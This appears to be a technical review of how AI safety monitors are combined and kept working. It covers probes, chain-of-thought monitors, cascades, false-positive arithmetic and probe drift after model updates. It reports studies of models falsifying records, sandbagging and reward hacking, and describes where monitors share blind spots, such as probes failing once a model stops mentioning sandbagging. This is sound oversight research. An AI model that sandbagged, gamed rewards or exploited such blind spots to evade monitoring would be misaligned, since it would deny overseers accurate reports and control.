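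Mentioning an evaluation to a model also differs from warning it about a monitor, because the mention may suggest that nothing in the task is real. In a separate part of their experiment, Qi and colleagues told the models that someone might check their records. The rate of false records rose in 5 of 35 combinations of model and scenario, fell in 7, and stayed the same in 23. This is only weak evidence that such warnings don't work, because the models rarely falsified records in that part of the experiment, so they had little room to improve.

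Telling a model that someone is reading its reasoning does not seem to make the reasoning more complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. It did in 21.8% of 1,911 trials with a monitoring notice, compared with 20.7% without one. With samples of this size, the notice is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than about 4 points. A developer therefore can't rely on a notice to fix a chain-of-thought monitor that misses what influenced an answer.

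However, a notice can change writing style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. They measured the ratio of different words to total words and how much it rose between the first and last rounds.

| What the prompt said | Average rise in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Human researchers are monitoring the debate | 24.9% |
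| Someone is monitoring it, with no institution named | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring it | 22.2% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring it | 17.7% |

The differences in vocabulary between conditions were statistically significant overall (p = 0.031), but each condition had only 20 debates. Message length differed much more clearly (p < 0.001), and the prompt that mentioned an audience produced the longest messages. Longer texts repeat more words, so length may explain part of the difference in vocabulary. An output classifier sensitive to length or style could therefore give different scores after a developer adds or rewords a notice, even if the model's conduct stays the same.

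## Combining monitors that only read

Monitors that only read do not change each other's inputs, and a read-only probe does not change the model's forward pass. If a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor both read the same finished session, each gives the score it would have given without the other. A second monitor may still add less than a developer expects, because it may miss the same cases as the first. But if one monitor's alarm blocks an action or determines which cases go on to the next stage, it changes what the other monitor reads.

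### Alarms from either monitor or from both

The simplest ways to combine two monitors are to raise an alarm when either one does, or only when both do. Suppose each monitor has an 80% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad cases, so the "either" rule catches 96%. It also raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless cases. The "both" rule catches only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of bad cases, but its false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

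Errors are often not independent, because a case that is hard for one monitor may be hard for the other. If each monitor misses a share m of bad cases, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both monitors miss 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 of bad cases, so the "either" rule catches 88% of them instead of the 96% it would catch if the errors were uncorrelated. The same formula works for false alarms, with m as the false-positive rate.

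| Rule | Correlation of errors | Bad cases caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | – | 80% | 1% |
| Either | 0 | 96% | 1.99% |
| Either | 0.5 | 88% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Both | 0.5 | 72% | 0.5% |

Correlation worsens the "both" rule's false-positive rate the most, raising it about fiftyfold. If a developer adds a second monitor to confirm the first one's alarms, it would remove only half of the false ones, rather than the 99% the developer might expect.

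The correlation between monitors has to be measured on bad cases alone or harmless cases alone. In a mixture, any two good monitors will tend to correlate because both respond to the bad cases.

Checking the "both" rule directly takes a lot of data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases that can certify a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below α, a developer needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) cases, even with the threshold set at the highest score among them. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, but about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Multiplying the two monitors' separate false-positive rates takes much less data, but it assumes the monitors are independent, which the developer needs to check.

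Developers can also add the two scores and set one threshold for the total, which can catch a case that falls just short of both separate thresholds. In an example where each method has a false-positive rate of 1% and the scores follow bell curves, one monitor catches 80% of bad cases, the "either" rule with stricter thresholds catches 92%, and the total of two independent scores catches 98%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the total catches 91%.

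### Choosing a rule by its cost

Which rule is better depends on how common bad cases are and what each kind of error costs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, calculates the expected cost per query as

p(1 − TPR)c₁ + (1 − p)FPR·c₂

Here p is the share of bad cases, TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, c₁ is the cost of a miss and c₂ the cost of a false alarm. Munigety's example is a system that drafts customer-service replies and sometimes addresses the wrong person. A miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, for about 30 seconds of an employee's time. With these costs and the two independent monitors above, the expected costs per 1,000 queries are:

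| Rule | 2% of cases are bad | 0.01% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $1,000 | $5.00 |
| One monitor | $204 | $5.20 |
| Either | $48 | $8.56 |
| Both | $360 | $1.84 |

When bad cases are common, the "either" rule is cheapest because misses account for most of the cost. When they are rare, a single monitor's false alarms cost more than the misses it prevents, and only the "both" rule is worth running. If the false alarms and misses each have a correlation of 0.5, the "both" rule's cost in the rare case nearly doubles, to $3.52. A miss that let someone build a weapon would cost far more than $50, so the "either" rule could be better there even when such cases are very rare.

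Munigety also tested the rules on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. One monitor used sparse autoencoder features that respond when the model is about to give a particular name, and the other was a hand-written rule that worked out the name from the sentence. Both monitors caught every case they were meant to catch. The autoencoder monitor had a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar sentences, 3% on sentences with new content and 4% on sentences with new phrasing. The "both" rule raised no false alarms on any of the three types of sentence.

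Munigety attributes this to the monitors having uncorrelated errors. But the hand-written rule never raised a false alarm in this test, so the "both" rule couldn't raise one either, whatever the correlation. The cost calculation is more realistic because it gives the hand-written rule a 5% failure rate. The "both" rule then caught at most 94% of errors, while the autoencoder monitor alone, with a stricter threshold, caught 99% with almost no false alarms and had the lowest cost. Munigety also says "both" is best when misses cost far more than false alarms, but the cost formula implies the opposite, since a higher cost for misses favours the rule that misses fewer errors.

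### Many chances to raise an alarm

A single monitor that checks an agent at every step works like an "either" rule, because one alarm at any step stops the session or sends it to a reviewer. Gao calculates that, with a 5% false-positive rate per check and independent errors, a harmless session has a 23% chance of a false alarm after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

Checks within one session are rarely independent, since the same unusual file or request may affect all of them. If ten checks each have a 5% false-positive rate and a developer doesn't know how their errors are related, the combined rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. More data on individual steps will not determine the combined rate, so developers have to measure it on whole sessions, or on whatever unit a reviewer has to deal with.

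When two monitors each run at every step, both effects apply. Results under the "both" rule also depend on whether the two alarms must come at the same step or only in the same session. Allowing alarms anywhere in the same session catches more, for instance when a probe responds to a plan and an output classifier responds to the action ten steps later, but it also gives unrelated false alarms more chances to coincide.

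### What the first stage passes on

A cascade runs a lightweight monitor on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the cases the first flags. The volume of text makes this attractive. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions that one Anthropic investigation of security incidents involved 481 million transcripts. A first stage that flagged 5% of them would leave about 24 million for the second.

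The second stage receives a much higher share of bad cases than the first. If 0.1% of a million cases are bad, the first stage receives 1,000 bad cases and 999,000 harmless ones. With a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, it passes on 900 of the bad cases and 49,950 of the harmless ones. The share of bad cases rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%.

This changes what a second-stage score means. Evidence that is 100 times as likely in a bad case as in a harmless one implies a 9% chance of a bad case in ordinary traffic, but a 64% chance after the first stage, provided the two stages' errors are independent. A monitor trained to output probabilities on ordinary traffic would therefore output numbers that are much too low when used as the second stage.

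The harmless cases change too, because the second stage receives only those the first stage flagged by mistake. In this example, a second stage with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 9,990 false alarms if it ran on all traffic. If its errors are unrelated to the first stage's, only about 500 of those fall among the cases it receives. If half of its false alarms are on cases the first stage also flagged, it raises 4,995, and its false-positive rate on the cases it receives is 10%. With a 90% true-positive rate, it catches 810 bad cases either way, so 62% of its alarms are correct in the first situation and 14% in the second. Developers therefore need to set the second stage's threshold on cases the first stage has flagged.

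The 100 bad cases that the first stage missed never reach the second stage, however good it is. A developer can check for misses by sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second stage, but only about one in 9,500 unflagged cases is bad, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Adding known bad cases to the traffic finds misses faster, though only of the kinds that the developer thought to add.

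A first monitor that blocks what it flags has the reverse effect, since the next one receives only what got through. With the two 80% monitors and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the first leaves 20 of every 100 bad cases, and the second catches eight of those. In the logs, the second monitor appears to have a 40% true-positive rate, although it would catch 80% of all bad cases if it ran alone. The 40% rate is the right one for deciding whether to run the second monitor behind the first, but a decision about replacing the first monitor with the second should use the 80% rate.

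In a live session, a block also changes what the agent writes next, and therefore what a chain-of-thought monitor reads. If the second stage is a language model and its prompt includes the first stage's verdict, it may repeat that verdict. This would make the two stages' errors more correlated, so a developer who wants an independent second verdict should leave the first one out of the prompt.

### Whether probes and text monitors miss the same cases

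Probes and text monitors may make the same mistakes even though they take different inputs. A model's activations represent the text it has read and written, so a probe may learn to detect the same giveaway phrases as a text monitor.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this with probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained models to show two of the behaviours without writing about them.

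| Behaviour | AUROC with the textual evidence | AUROC on models that never mention the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The probe did little better than guessing at detecting sandbagging once the model stopped mentioning it. A chain-of-thought monitor would lose its evidence in the same cases, which suggests that the two monitors miss some of the same sandbagging. The AUROC figures don't show how much, because they don't count the cases that both miss. Training a model not to mention a behaviour may also change how its activations represent that behaviour, so the probe may work better or worse on models that don't mention it for other reasons.

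Some unspoken states can still be detected inside the model, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed for evaluation awareness. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports another example with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a route its developers didn't intend, such as copying an answer from memory. Its researchers built a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic code examples, and the direction also responded to ordinary web text about cheating and gaming a metric. Their probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. The text monitors may also have caught cases that the probes missed, so it's unclear how much the two overlap.

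The three open models in Goodfire's tests hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of attempts, so false alarms matter less there than in traffic where one case in a thousand is bad. The high rate also makes the "either" rule more attractive, along with any monitor that catches even a few extra cases.

Shared labels are another likely source of shared errors. Developers often have a language model label the training examples for a probe. If the labelling model misses some kind of deception, the probe learns to classify it as honest, and a text monitor based on the same model will probably miss it too. Testing the probe and the monitor against that model's labels would not reveal the problem.

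### How much activations add to a text monitor

Gao measured how much activations add to a text monitor when the false-positive rate is limited. In each test, one monitor used only text, one used only activations and one used both. The tests covered whether a user's message described a high-stakes situation, whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, and whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The table shows the share of positive cases that each monitor caught, with thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate below 5% or 10%.

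| Test | Budget | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 5% | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| High-stakes messages | 10% | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Future refusals | 5% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Future refusals | 10% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Hidden instructions | 10% | 58% | 53% | 58% |

The largest gain, on high-stakes messages at the 5% budget, is the least surprising because the text monitor in that test looked only at words and phrases. A language model reading the same messages might have closed much of the gap. At the 10% budget, the 8-point gain could be due to chance.

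The refusal test is more informative because its text monitor also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the monitored model. Adding activations still raised detection by 11 points at the 5% budget. When test requests that had also appeared in the training data were excluded, the gain was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 12. At the 5% budget, the combined monitor caught no more refusals than the activations alone. A model's refusals depend on its training, which has to be inferred from outside but may be reflected directly in its activations.

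On hidden instructions, adding activations to the text monitor did not improve detection. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught two of 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one. At the 10% budget, both monitors caught the same cases and raised false alarms on 20% of the negative cases, twice the budget, because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Combining two monitors does not protect against this if the new traffic raises both scores. The test had slightly fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set, so the detection rates are rough.

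The hidden-instruction test also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to which probe to add. A version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole request caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget, even though its AUROC was 0.92 and the text monitor's was 0.79. The two AUROC figures count repeated attempts differently.

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compares probes with a simpler signal, the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to its most likely next token. Models tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low, so a probe that predicts mistakes may only be measuring confidence. In GPT-2, the correlation between a probe's score and the model's prediction error was 0.55, but it fell to 0.28 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. Across 13 models, these controls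 removed an average of 58% of the correlation.

The rest of the signal still helped to find errors. Carmichael trained probes on Wikipedia text and applied them unchanged to question-answering tasks. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, with 20% of cases flagged, the probe caught errors that the confidence check missed, and these made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. Random flags could produce a similar gain. If the confidence check misses 60% of errors, flagging 20% of cases at random will catch a fifth of those, or 12% of all errors. The correlations that remain after the controls are therefore better evidence that the probes add something. Because the comparison was with confidence, it gives little indication of what a probe would add to a language model that reads the answers.

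The size of the remaining signal varied sharply between models. It persisted in Mistral 7B but was almost absent in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a similar design. In the Pythia family, the signal collapsed in every tested model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, although their sizes differed by a factor of 3.5. It was present early in these models' training, then disappeared even as their predictions improved. A probe that complements a text monitor on one model may therefore not do so on another.

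### What a perfect text monitor could miss

Information theory puts a limit on how much activations can add. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the written reasoning with the best possible one that also reads activations. Their accuracies A₁ and A₂ satisfy

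0 ≤ A₂ − A₁ ≤ √(2I)

Here, I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the activations reveal about the monitored property to someone who already knows the text. With natural logarithms, the gap is at most 20 percentage points when I is 0.02, and at most 10 when I is 0.005. For a yes-or-no property, I is at most 0.69. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound is 100 points or more, so it no longer limits the gap.

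The left-hand side shows that adding activations never hurts an ideal monitor. Real monitors can still do worse with them, as in the hidden-instruction test, where the combined monitor did slightly worse than the text monitor at the 5% budget. A trained monitor has to learn from limited examples how much weight to give each input, so an input with little new information mostly adds noise.

For an ordinary transformer, the limit can be zero. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so someone with the complete text and the model's weights could compute them too. The activations then add no information to the full record, and I is 0. I can be above 0 when the text monitor sees less than the model did, such as a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, or a conversation without the system prompt.

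Real monitors fall far short of this ideal, so probes can help. A small text monitor may be unable to work out that one line of a long program leaks passwords, even though the program contains that fact. If a model reading the program has worked this out and its activations represent the conclusion, a linear probe can extract it without repeating the work. Anwar and colleagues make the same argument for written reasoning, which can help a limited monitor more than the final output does because it states what the output leaves implicit.

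They also divide a text monitor's errors into two kinds. The monitor may wrongly predict what the model will do, or it may predict the action correctly but fail to recognise it as bad. Using a copy of the watched model as the monitor removes the first kind of error in theory, because the copy interprets the reasoning exactly as the original does, but it doesn't reduce the second kind. A developer who wants two monitors with different blind spots could pair such a copy with a monitor that has other training data and other instructions about what counts as bad.

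### How companies combine monitors

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade of classifiers that guards against jailbreaks. Classifiers that need little computation screen every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more. The system also combines the scores of linear probes with those of a separate classifier. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm there adds some computation but doesn't refuse a user's request.

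*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a similar design. Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the researchers developed new kinds of probe. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to classify the same text gave the best accuracy while using little compute. The work informed the misuse probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

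Probes suit the first stage because they add so little overhead. Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay was too small to detect for single requests and was 0.067% for batches of eight. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation.

Companies are also using activations to make up for text that has become less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into sentences, although the interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

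These translations can include false claims about the text the model has read. Munigety, summarising the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, notes that further training did not make such claims rarer. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. A monitor could therefore wait for a claim to recur before raising an alarm, which amounts to a "both" rule applied to neighbouring tokens. Those tokens share most of their context, so errors in their translations are probably correlated, and the second reading will remove fewer false alarms than an independent one would.

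If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, the choice of rule will matter more. In the example with two independent monitors, if the text monitor's true-positive rate falls from 80% to 50%, the "either" rule catches 90% instead of 96%, and the "both" rule catches 40% instead of 64%.

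## How editing or retraining a model affects its monitors

A developer usually fits a probe to one version of a model and chooses the alarm threshold for that version. The developer may later change the weights by correcting a fact the model gets wrong, compressing the model to save memory, or training it on new data. The probe still produces scores, but nothing in the software shows whether they mean the same thing as before.

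### Changing a model more than once

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of repeated changes to one model. Its measures also apply to monitors, though it did not include any. The study combined three kinds of intervention, mostly on Llama-3 8B. Knowledge editing replaces single facts. Compression shrinks a model by rounding its weights or setting some to zero. Unlearning tries to remove unwanted knowledge, in this case about biological and cyber weapons. The researchers tested 417 combinations and applied each pair in both orders.

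Let κ be the success of one intervention on a scale from 0 to 1, measured after the developer has applied both A and B. The two measures are then

order-free error = 1 − max(κ for A then B, κ for B then A)

order sensitivity = |κ for A then B − κ for B then A|

Suppose an edit succeeds on 90% of facts if the developer compresses the model first, and on 60% if the edit comes first. The order-free error is the failure rate in the better order, 0.10, and the order sensitivity is the difference between the two success rates, 0.30. The paper's printed formula for order-free error uses the smaller success rate, but its text and tables use the larger.

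The table gives some of the results for edits. The last two columns follow from the two measures.

| Editing method | Other intervention | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ, which rounds weights to 4 bits | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, which also rounds to 4 bits | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
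| MEMIT | Wanda, which sets 25% of weights to zero | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference, an unlearning method | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU, another unlearning method | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Compression generally weakened edits, and unlearning often worked less well on a compressed model. Edits survived better when the researchers set weights to zero before editing, but with GPTQ they survived better when editing came first. A general knowledge test did not reveal these problems. With MEMIT and Wanda, changing the order changed edit success by 24 points but made no difference to the model's score on that test.

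Order-free error includes failures that the editing method would have caused on its own. To isolate the interaction, a researcher also needs the result for each intervention alone. The same is true when steering vectors are applied together.

Later work tested what happens when an edited model is trained further. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), training all of a model's weights damaged a much larger share of edits than LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared edited facts with those GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. Editing reduced the model's retention of original facts from 100% to about 80%, and further training barely changed that figure. The edited facts survived further training less well, so a developer who corrects a model by editing needs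 to recheck the correction after each round of training.

### Why a probe ages

After an update, the same text produces an activation h′ instead of h, and the score of a probe with weights w changes by w·(h′ − h). If the probe becomes less accurate, the model may have stopped representing the property, or it may still represent it in a direction that w no longer matches. A developer can tell which by fitting a new probe to the updated model. If the new probe works, the property is still readable.

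*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how much the probe direction for evaluation awareness changes during training, using saved versions of Olmo models from each stage. The directions in the base model and the later versions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the later versions, the similarity was at least 0.998. Nearly all the change therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, in which the model learns from example answers.

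A probe trained on the base model can become less accurate if an update changes the direction that separates harmful from harmless cases. Suppose the averages for the two groups lie 3 standard deviations apart along the base model's direction, and activations vary equally in every direction. If the update rotates that direction until its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.72, the averages are only 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 standard deviations apart along the old probe's direction. The probe's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.94. If the harmless average stays at 0 and the threshold at 2, its true-positive rate falls from 84% to 56%. A new probe trained on the updated model would restore both figures.

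New probes tend to work well on updated models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), new probes for truth made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo-3 models than on the base models, regardless of the number of labelled examples. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes for information in the prompt rose from 79% on base OLMo-2-7B to 95% on its first fine-tuned version, then levelled off.

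The same study followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling the information fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend. A probe can therefore still read information that the model has become worse at using.

How quickly a probe ages also depends on which tokens it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text. Probes from the base model still worked on the post-trained model when they read the text itself. Averaged over models, the separation between the classes shrank by at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. The changes from post-training appeared after the text, where the model forms its answer. At the last position, even new probes often worked worse on the post-trained model than on the base model. A probe that reads the last token of a prompt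 may therefore age faster than one that reads earlier tokens.

### How much accuracy safety probes lose

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how much performance probes lose when the model they read is updated. Duan fitted probes to the last prompt token in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. The updates either rounded the weights to fewer bits or trained the model with LoRA on general instructions, safety or the removal of private information. With four kinds of probe, six layers and five probes for each combination, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

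| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the main weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a model with rounded weights | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Compression hardly affected these probes, although it often damaged edits in the 2024 experiments. An edit depends on a specific change to the weights, which rounding may partly undo, while a probe reads a direction that the whole model produces.

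The merged version of LoRA serves as a control. It makes the same change to the model but runs as ordinary weights, without a separate adapter. The losses were nearly identical in both versions, so they came from the training rather than from how the software served the model.

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with 57% of them losing at least 0.05. The share was 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, 21% for those that detect high-stakes situations, and 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the updates trained the model to remove private information from text, which may have changed the representation that the privacy probes use. But safety training left the probes for unsafe requests comparatively stable, so training on a behaviour does not always degrade the matching probe.

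A monitor's AUROC can also fall only slightly while its detection rate at strict thresholds falls much more. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the models. Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.72 after an update. Recovering 98.1% of the loss would bring it to 0.857. If we treat the probe as one more intervention, the better order is to update the model first and fit the probe afterwards. The order-free error, which remains even in the better order, is then 0.143, and 0.14 of that was present before the update. The order sensitivity is 0.137, which is the AUROC lost by not refitting the probe.

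Developers with many probes can use predicted losses to decide which to test first after an update. Duan trained a model to predict each probe's loss from facts available before the update, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and the distance between its two classes. For types of update the model had never seen, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions are accurate enough to set priorities, but developers still need to test the probes.

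### Realigning activations without labels

Refitting a probe can require new labels, especially if they describe the model's own behaviour, which the update may have changed. Realignment keeps the old probe and translates the new activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and records each pair of activations. A standard fitting procedure then finds a matrix A and a vector c for which

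Ah′ + c ≈ h

The translation is an affine map, Ah′ + c, which multiplies the activation h′ by a matrix A and adds a constant shift c. The old probe then scores the translated activation as w·(Ah′ + c) + b.

Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 gave a score of 1 before the update and gives −2 after it. With enough pairs, fitting recovers the matrix that turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), and the score is 1 again.

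Duan tried realignment in 216 cases. In 111 of them the probe had become bad enough to need repair, and realignment repaired every one. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but probes typically regained much more. Privacy probes had started at an AUROC of 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched activations from different prompts, the probes got worse.

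Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes became outdated much faster in small models during continued training. Within 1,500 training steps, the old probes did little better than chance. An affine map fitted without labels restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing them across roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

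Realignment can't restore information that the model no longer holds. When Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to a simplified reconstruction of those activations, newly fitted probes also lost accuracy. The models still predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the loss.

Realignment also aims to undo every difference between the two versions' activations, even those that training was meant to produce. If training has made a model more honest on the prompts used to fit the map, the old and new activations should differ on those prompts. The map may then shift activations from honest behaviour back towards those from dishonest behaviour. Fitting the map on prompts unrelated to the monitored behaviour reduces this risk.

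### Thresholds that fail after an update

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still fail in use, because the update can move the probe's scores past a fixed threshold, much as steering does. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tests this on 16 public updates, including the step from a base model to its chat version. The researchers fitted probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would raise an alarm. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to the updated models.

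In 10 of 18 tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The table shows four of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
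| OLMo-2-7B, next training stage | 1.05 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because the researchers averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) On a million harmless prompts, this would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In the second row, the monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before, with hardly any false alarms to signal a change. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would have flagged none of the 18 tests.

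The OLMo-2 results agree with the measurements of probe directions, which also changed most between the base model and the first fine-tuned one. But the prompt format changed at that stage too, from plain text to a chat layout, so the new weights may not account for the whole effect.

The type of training also matters, and training a model to be safer may disturb a safety probe most. After 25 steps of LoRA training on safety data, the probe's false-positive rate on Mistral-7B reached 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions.

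#### Estimating the new false-positive rate

The update changes both the average score of harmless prompts and how widely the scores vary. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the new false-positive rate is about

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

Here T is the old threshold, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the harmless scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, so a threshold of 2.33 gave a rate of 1%. If the mean rises to 0.5, the rate becomes 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, the rate becomes 6.4%.

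Changes in both the mean and the spread mattered in the experiments. Among 120 tests at individual layers where the false-positive rate had clearly changed, a model that used both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 86% of cases, compared with 27% for a model that used only the mean.

A developer can calculate the estimate from stored harmless prompts, without new labels. It flagged 92% of the layers where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the layers where the rate had changed that much. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold worked about as well as the estimate, flagging 94% of those layers and correctly passing 89% of the others.

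#### Setting the threshold again

To reset a threshold, the developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and picks a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In nine tests with 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset can be further off, because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts reach the threshold. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts the monitor receives in use.

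Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the probe's ability to separate the classes. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the true-positive rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. The 79% in the table came with the extra false alarms. In most of the other tests, the rate after the reset was close to the original or higher.

A developer who has no stored harmless prompts could set the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of ordinary traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update, most of the flagged prompts were harmful. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

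A developer who realigns a stale probe still has to reset its threshold. Realignment kept AUROC high in every test, but it did not reliably preserve the false-positive rate. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate the activations, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Duan's finding that realignment repaired every stale probe therefore applies only to how well the probes rank inputs.

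### Features that change their effect

Training can also change the effect of steering with a direction. When Anthropic tried to explain how the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview had changed during post-training, it found that steering with the same feature often had a different effect at different stages of that training, according to the system card. It also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activity over training.

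If training changes how strongly a feature affects behaviour, the feature's activity becomes a poor guide to its influence. Suppose each unit of activity adds 4 percentage points to the rate of some bad behaviour before training and 1 point after it. If the activity doubles from 1 to 2, a monitor shows a sharp rise, but the feature's contribution has fallen from 4 points to 2. Steering strengths and lists of side effects from an earlier version may be wrong for the same reason, so a developer needs to measure them again on the version in use.

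Anthropic also used features to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for problems such as reward hacking. It sometimes fixed the problems it found, but never used the features' activity directly as a training signal.

### Using probes as a training signal

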